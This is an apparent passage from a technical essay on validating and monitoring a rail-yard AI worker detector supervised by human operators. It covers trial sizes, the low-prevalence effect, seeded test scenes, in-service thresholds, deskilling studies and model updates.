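Time also limits how carefully a team can answer. Kirwan reports that each review typically took a full day. Eight hours for 165 questions would allow about three minutes each. Many questions did not apply at that stage of design, which left more time for the others, but in a few minutes a team can only report evidence that already exists.

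Without a list, however, a team may not notice that the evidence is missing. The weak answers can be criticized because Kirwan's format required the teams to give a reason, and the same reviews produced the 27 issues for the cockpit assistant. Dropping the list would remove the paperwork but would not correct the bad assumptions.

A better remedy is to split questions that contain two demands, and to decide before a trial which result would count as a "no". For the yard, "Do operators trust the detector appropriately?" would become "How often do operators fail to brake for a worker the detector has missed?" and "How often do they overrule a correct stop?" Each rate needs a limit, and somebody outside the design team should check the answers.

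Kirwan also asks the harder question of how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail. A list cannot remove complacency, but the analyst can include it in the stated conditions. The 90 per cent assumption for the yard would then apply to operators who have supervised a reliable detector for months, and the owner could not claim credit for how operators perform in their first week.

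## Testing the requirements and watching them in service

Verification checks whether a system meets a requirement, and validation checks whether meeting that requirement makes the system safe enough. In the yard, an engineer can verify that the display marks an unreadable stretch of track at least 60 metres ahead by driving the locomotive into low sun and measuring the distance. Only validation would reveal that an operator with six locomotives needs a longer warning, and that the display could therefore pass every time and still not protect a worker.

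Testers need trials with people to verify and validate a requirement about what people do. To verify that operators brake in time for at least 90 per cent of the visible workers the detector misses, a tester has to show operators such misses and count how often they brake in time. To validate the requirement, the tester needs evidence that the operators, scenes and working conditions in the trial resemble those in the yard. The tester also has to use the calculation of joint misses to show that 90 per cent is enough to meet the target for the whole system.

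Mathematical proof cannot yet replace counting the detector's errors. Researchers can prove that a small neural network's output stays the same when its input changes within set limits. But the National Academies reported in 2025 that the networks these methods could handle were orders of magnitude smaller than those then used for perception, and that a change in the weather is often hard to express as a simple change to an image. They also found that ML researchers usually evaluate only a model's accuracy, which leaves a gap in methods for testing the system around it.

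Engineers can start validation with little effort by consulting future users. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care. Clinicians might point out in interviews that staff have to keep their core skills to take over when the pump fails, and their feedback on a prototype indicates how far the design meets that need. York does not treat consultation as sufficient. Interviews can reveal a requirement that engineers forgot, but they are weak evidence that people would meet a requirement in practice. For example, the Swedish drivers who hit the obstacle would presumably have said beforehand that they would brake for it.

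### Choosing operators, failures and alerts

After the 737 MAX accidents, a committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process recommended testing several failure scenarios with trained pilots who resemble the eventual users. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives advice on choosing these pilots. Airline pilots are generally the closest match. A manufacturer's test pilot who helped develop the design or the scenarios should not take part. The sample should include some pilots with roughly the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000 hours. Participants need enough training that a problem with the design cannot be attributed to their lack of knowledge, but the training should not emphasize the failure being tested.

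For the yard, the sample should include new operators, former train drivers, and operators who have supervised a reliable detector for months. The tester should report each group's results separately, because an average could hide a group that fails.

The tester then chooses which failures to inject and what else the operator sees and hears. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the alerts that a faulty sensor also set off. A tester in the yard could make the opposite mistake by pausing the scene or playing a sound when the detector misses someone, giving the operator a warning the real system does not provide.

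| Injected failure | What should accompany it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a visible worker | No alert, correct outlines around other workers, and an ordinary radio call | Whether the operator brakes within eight seconds of the worker reaching the 45-metre point |
| The detector loses a worker who kneels behind a buffer after the locomotive has stopped | The outline disappears, and the manager asks by radio why the wagons are late | Whether the operator records that somebody is there |
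| Low sun hides a stretch of track | The "unchecked" mark, and the usual number of false alarms | Whether the locomotive stops before the stretch |
| The video freezes | The freeze warning, and any other alerts that the lost link would trigger | How long the operator takes to identify the problem |

Real misses make the best scenes for the first row, but a good detector produces few of them and may produce none in thousands of test encounters. If there are none, the tester has to use misses from earlier versions or stage difficult scenes until the detector fails. Running more trials with the same scenes would not show whether those scenes resemble the ones the detector will miss in service.

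GAMA recommends three to five crews for a certification test, and more than three if the design is especially novel or complex. Groups this small can find design problems. If an alert confuses one crew in four, a test with five crews has a 76 per cent chance of exposing the problem. But a test this small provides very little information about how often crews fail.

### How many trials

Suppose that operators brake in time in all of *n* independent trials. Their true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

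(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Where the figure matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | The top of GAMA's range for crews |
| 20 | 14% | The number cited for controllability in ISO 26262 |
| 29 | 10% | The yard's limit for operators |
| About 300 | 1% | A conditional miss rate of 0.01 |
| About 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | The yard's detector, if operators miss three in ten of its misses |

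ISO 26262 cites 20 clean runs as evidence for controllability class C2, in which at least 90 per cent of drivers can avoid harm, but 20 clean runs support a figure of only about 85 per cent. An engineer would need 29 clean runs to show 90 per cent, and about 300 to show the 99 per cent that class C1 requires.

A test that permits no misses is also hard to pass. If the yard's operators miss 5 per cent of people, half of what the limit allows, they have less than a one-in-four chance of completing 29 trials without a miss. With 76 trials, the tester can permit three misses and draw the same conclusion, and these operators would pass nearly half the time. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after each miss until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

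A common correction for the similarity between one person's results divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per operator and *r* is the correlation between those results. If 20 operators each do 15 trials and *r* is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 125 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

The detector's 9,000 encounters are harder to collect. At one encounter per 100 operating hours, they would take 900,000 hours, or more than a century for one locomotive running day and night. The developers therefore have to stage most of the encounters or replay recorded ones, with enough variety that they don't all show the same few workers. If low sun has its own limit, it needs its own set of encounters.

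Testing the detector and the operator separately takes much less testing than evaluating them together. A joint test would need about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss to show that both miss the same person at most once in 10,000 encounters. Separate tests need about 9,000 encounters without a miss to show that the detector misses at most 1 person in 3,000, and nine trials without a miss to show that operators miss at most three in ten of the people the detector misses. This works only if the scenes in the operators' trials match the detector's real misses. The combined confidence is also lower, because two claims that each have 95 per cent confidence are guaranteed only 90 per cent confidence together.

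### People miss what they rarely see

If a detector misses one person in 3,000, the yard's operators will need to catch a miss about once in 300,000 operating hours. In a simulator, an operator might face a miss every ten minutes. This makes trials practical but too easy, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known demonstration of this effect, by Wolfe and others. People searching for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. With a similar increase, the yard's operators would go from meeting their 10 per cent limit to missing three times as many people as it allows.

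The effect appears in many kinds of visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly on average, though it may have in individual studies. Expertise made no reliable difference. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

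People miss dangerous targets more often when those targets are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and learned after each one whether they had been right. The drivers missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4 per cent of clips contained a hazard as when 50 per cent did. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment closer to the yard's conditions, in which people watched simulated video from several security cameras. They missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

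Expecting a hazard may also shorten response times in a trial. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning as a road hazard appeared took 0.28 seconds on average to respond when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when half did. These figures come from two separate experiments, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But if operators in a trial know that something is about to go wrong, their response times will probably be too short to use in setting a time budget.

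Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when people learned immediately after each trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A radiologist may wait years to learn about a missed cancer, but a yard operator sees within seconds that the track was empty, because the locomotive rolls over it. The yard therefore probably resembles the experiments with the larger effect.

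The best trial would give each operator one surprise after a long uneventful period, as the Swedish researchers did after 30 minutes of driving. Only each operator's first surprise counts, so 29 trials without a miss would require 29 operators. Demonstrating a conditional miss rate of 0.01 would require about 300 operators, which is more than most yards employ.

Even an eight-hour simulated shift does not closely reproduce years without a miss, and extrapolating from experiments is risky. Few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in less than 1 per cent of trials. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. Neither source covers an event that happens once in 300,000 hours. The analyst should therefore treat the trial result as a best case. If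 operators miss 10 per cent of targets in the simulator, the analyst might assume 30 per cent in the safety case and require a detector that misses at most 1 in 3,000.

### Seeding test events into normal work

Most remedies for the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they have not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven approaches, and only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. That approach also increased false alarms.

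Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra trials through the work. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 25 of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 test displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent. The benefit seemed to come mainly from expecting more targets, not from the feedback alone.

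When the test displays contained only one of two target letters, students became no better at finding the other. If the yard's seeded scenes all show standing workers in orange vests, operators may be no more likely to notice a kneeling worker in a dark cape. The test displays also contained two-thirds of the targets students saw in the first experiment. One seeded miss a week is far more frequent than the yard's real misses, but may still be too rare to have the same effect.

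Feedback in the yard should follow only the seeded scenes, because confirming every empty stretch would strengthen the expectation that nobody is there. The owner can show these scenes as recorded runs while the real locomotive is stopped.

The main alternative is to add a second operator. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. However, both people may be reluctant to report a rare target. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements reduced most errors. It did not reduce misses in one condition where only 10 per cent of cases were targets, because individuals missed more than half of the targets and so the majority was usually wrong about them. The yard can avoid this by letting either operator brake without the other's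 agreement, but it would have to pay for twice as many operators.

### What to record in service

Accidents are too rare to show whether the yard still meets its target. To demonstrate at most one strike in a million hours, the owner would need about three million hours without one. A fleet of 50 locomotives, each running 2,000 hours a year, would take 30 years to accumulate that many. The owner therefore has to monitor more frequent events whose rates are likely to change before anyone gets hurt. The thresholds in the table are examples.

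| What to record | What a change could mean | Threshold for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, when the operator brakes before the detector does or tries to release a brake that the detector is holding | A rise could mean a new weakness in the detector, or distrust. A fall could mean a better detector, or less checking. | The monthly rate doubles or halves |
| Response times to alerts and seeded scenes | Slower responses could mean complacency, a higher workload or a worse display | More than one response in 20 takes over eight seconds |
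| Agreement with wrong outputs | A rise could mean growing automation bias | Operators miss 14 of 80 seeded scenes in a month |
| Exits from the operating domain | Fog, darkness or dirt may be more common than the analyst assumed | Any exit without an alert, or twice the expected hours outside the domain |

A drop in overrides is ambiguous, so the owner should compare it with operators' results on seeded scenes. If operators still catch the seeded misses, the detector has probably improved, but if they catch fewer, they have probably stopped checking.

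Agreement with wrong outputs is hard to measure because nobody in the control room knows at the time that the output is wrong. The owner can find some errors later by having someone review samples of video slowly, comparing the detector's output with another sensor's, and asking track workers to report near misses. Seeded scenes are easier to score because the owner already knows the answer.

A threshold should be low enough to catch a real change but high enough that ordinary variation rarely reaches it. If 20 operators each see one seeded scene a week, the owner has about 80 results a month. If the operators' true miss rate is 10 per cent, they will reach a threshold of 14 misses a month by chance about once in three years. If the rate has doubled to 20 per cent, they will reach it in about three months out of four.

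The owner also has to decide in advance how to respond when the threshold is crossed. Airport screeners, for example, have to take remedial training if their monthly performance on seeded images of weapons falls below a standard, according to Becker and colleagues. In the yard, the response could be an immediate limit of 5 km/h and a review of the detector, the display and the operators' workload. Disciplining operators would give them a reason to hide the overrides and near misses that the owner needs to know about.

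### Working without the machine

Operators sometimes have to work without the detector, for example during a fault or in thick fog, and they may do this less well after months of relying on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss of skill among doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

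In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

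The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not rule out that busier doctors looked less carefully. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would happen if their earlier results were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

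It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' abilities would be unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. The same reasoning makes it less likely that three months of AI use eroded skills built over an average of 27.6 years. A loss of attention or motivation, which the researchers also suggest, is more plausible.

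A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
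|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the differences between the first and last periods was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if the effect fades once doctors stop using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest.

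In a study by Okumura and others, detection without AI did not decline over three years. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring, but doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

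The Polish design is closer to the yard's problem, because when the detector drops out for an hour, someone who has relied on it all week has to work without it. The owner can schedule regular sessions without the detector to test operators' skills and give them practice. To tell whether performance has fallen, the owner needs to collect results for comparison before introducing the detector.

### When the model changes

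Evidence about operators applies only to the version of the detector they supervised. An update can change which people the detector misses, and operators may be worse at catching the new misses. Suppose the old version misses ten people in 10,000 encounters, eight of them in glare. The display warns of glare, so operators catch 90 per cent of the misses there but only half of the others. The new version misses nobody in glare but five people in other conditions. If operators still catch half of those, the number of uncaught misses rises from an average of 1.8 to 2.5 per 10,000 encounters, although the detector misses half as many people.

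| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's misses in 10,000 encounters | 10 | 5 |
| Operators' conditional miss rate | 18% | 50% |
| Both miss, in 10,000 encounters | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The update would have passed a test of the detector alone, because the new detector misses half as many people, but joint misses rise by nearly 40 per cent.

The new version can also change the timing. If it recognises everyone 5 metres later, its miss rate stays the same, but an operator checking for missing outlines loses almost two of the eight seconds available. A change in false alarms can alter how much operators trust the detector, and a new display can make what they learned in training incorrect.

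The safety case should record which versions of the model and display each operator trial used. After an update, the developers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and list the people whom only the new version misses. If operators have already shown that they catch similar misses, and the timing, false alarms and display have not changed, the old evidence may still apply. Otherwise, the tester needs to run a new trial that includes the new misses.

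Each round of testing also needs some new encounters. If developers keep adjusting the detector until it passes the same 9,000 encounters, they have fitted it to the test, and a result with no misses no longer supports a miss rate of 1 in 3,000. Operators also need new scenes, because they remember ones they have seen before.

EASA's proposed ban on learning in service would prevent the detector from changing between tests, but a planned update would still change it. The yard's owner can keep the old version in control while the new one runs in the background and records what it would have done. This also reveals some of the new version's real misses, which the tester can use in the next trial with operators.
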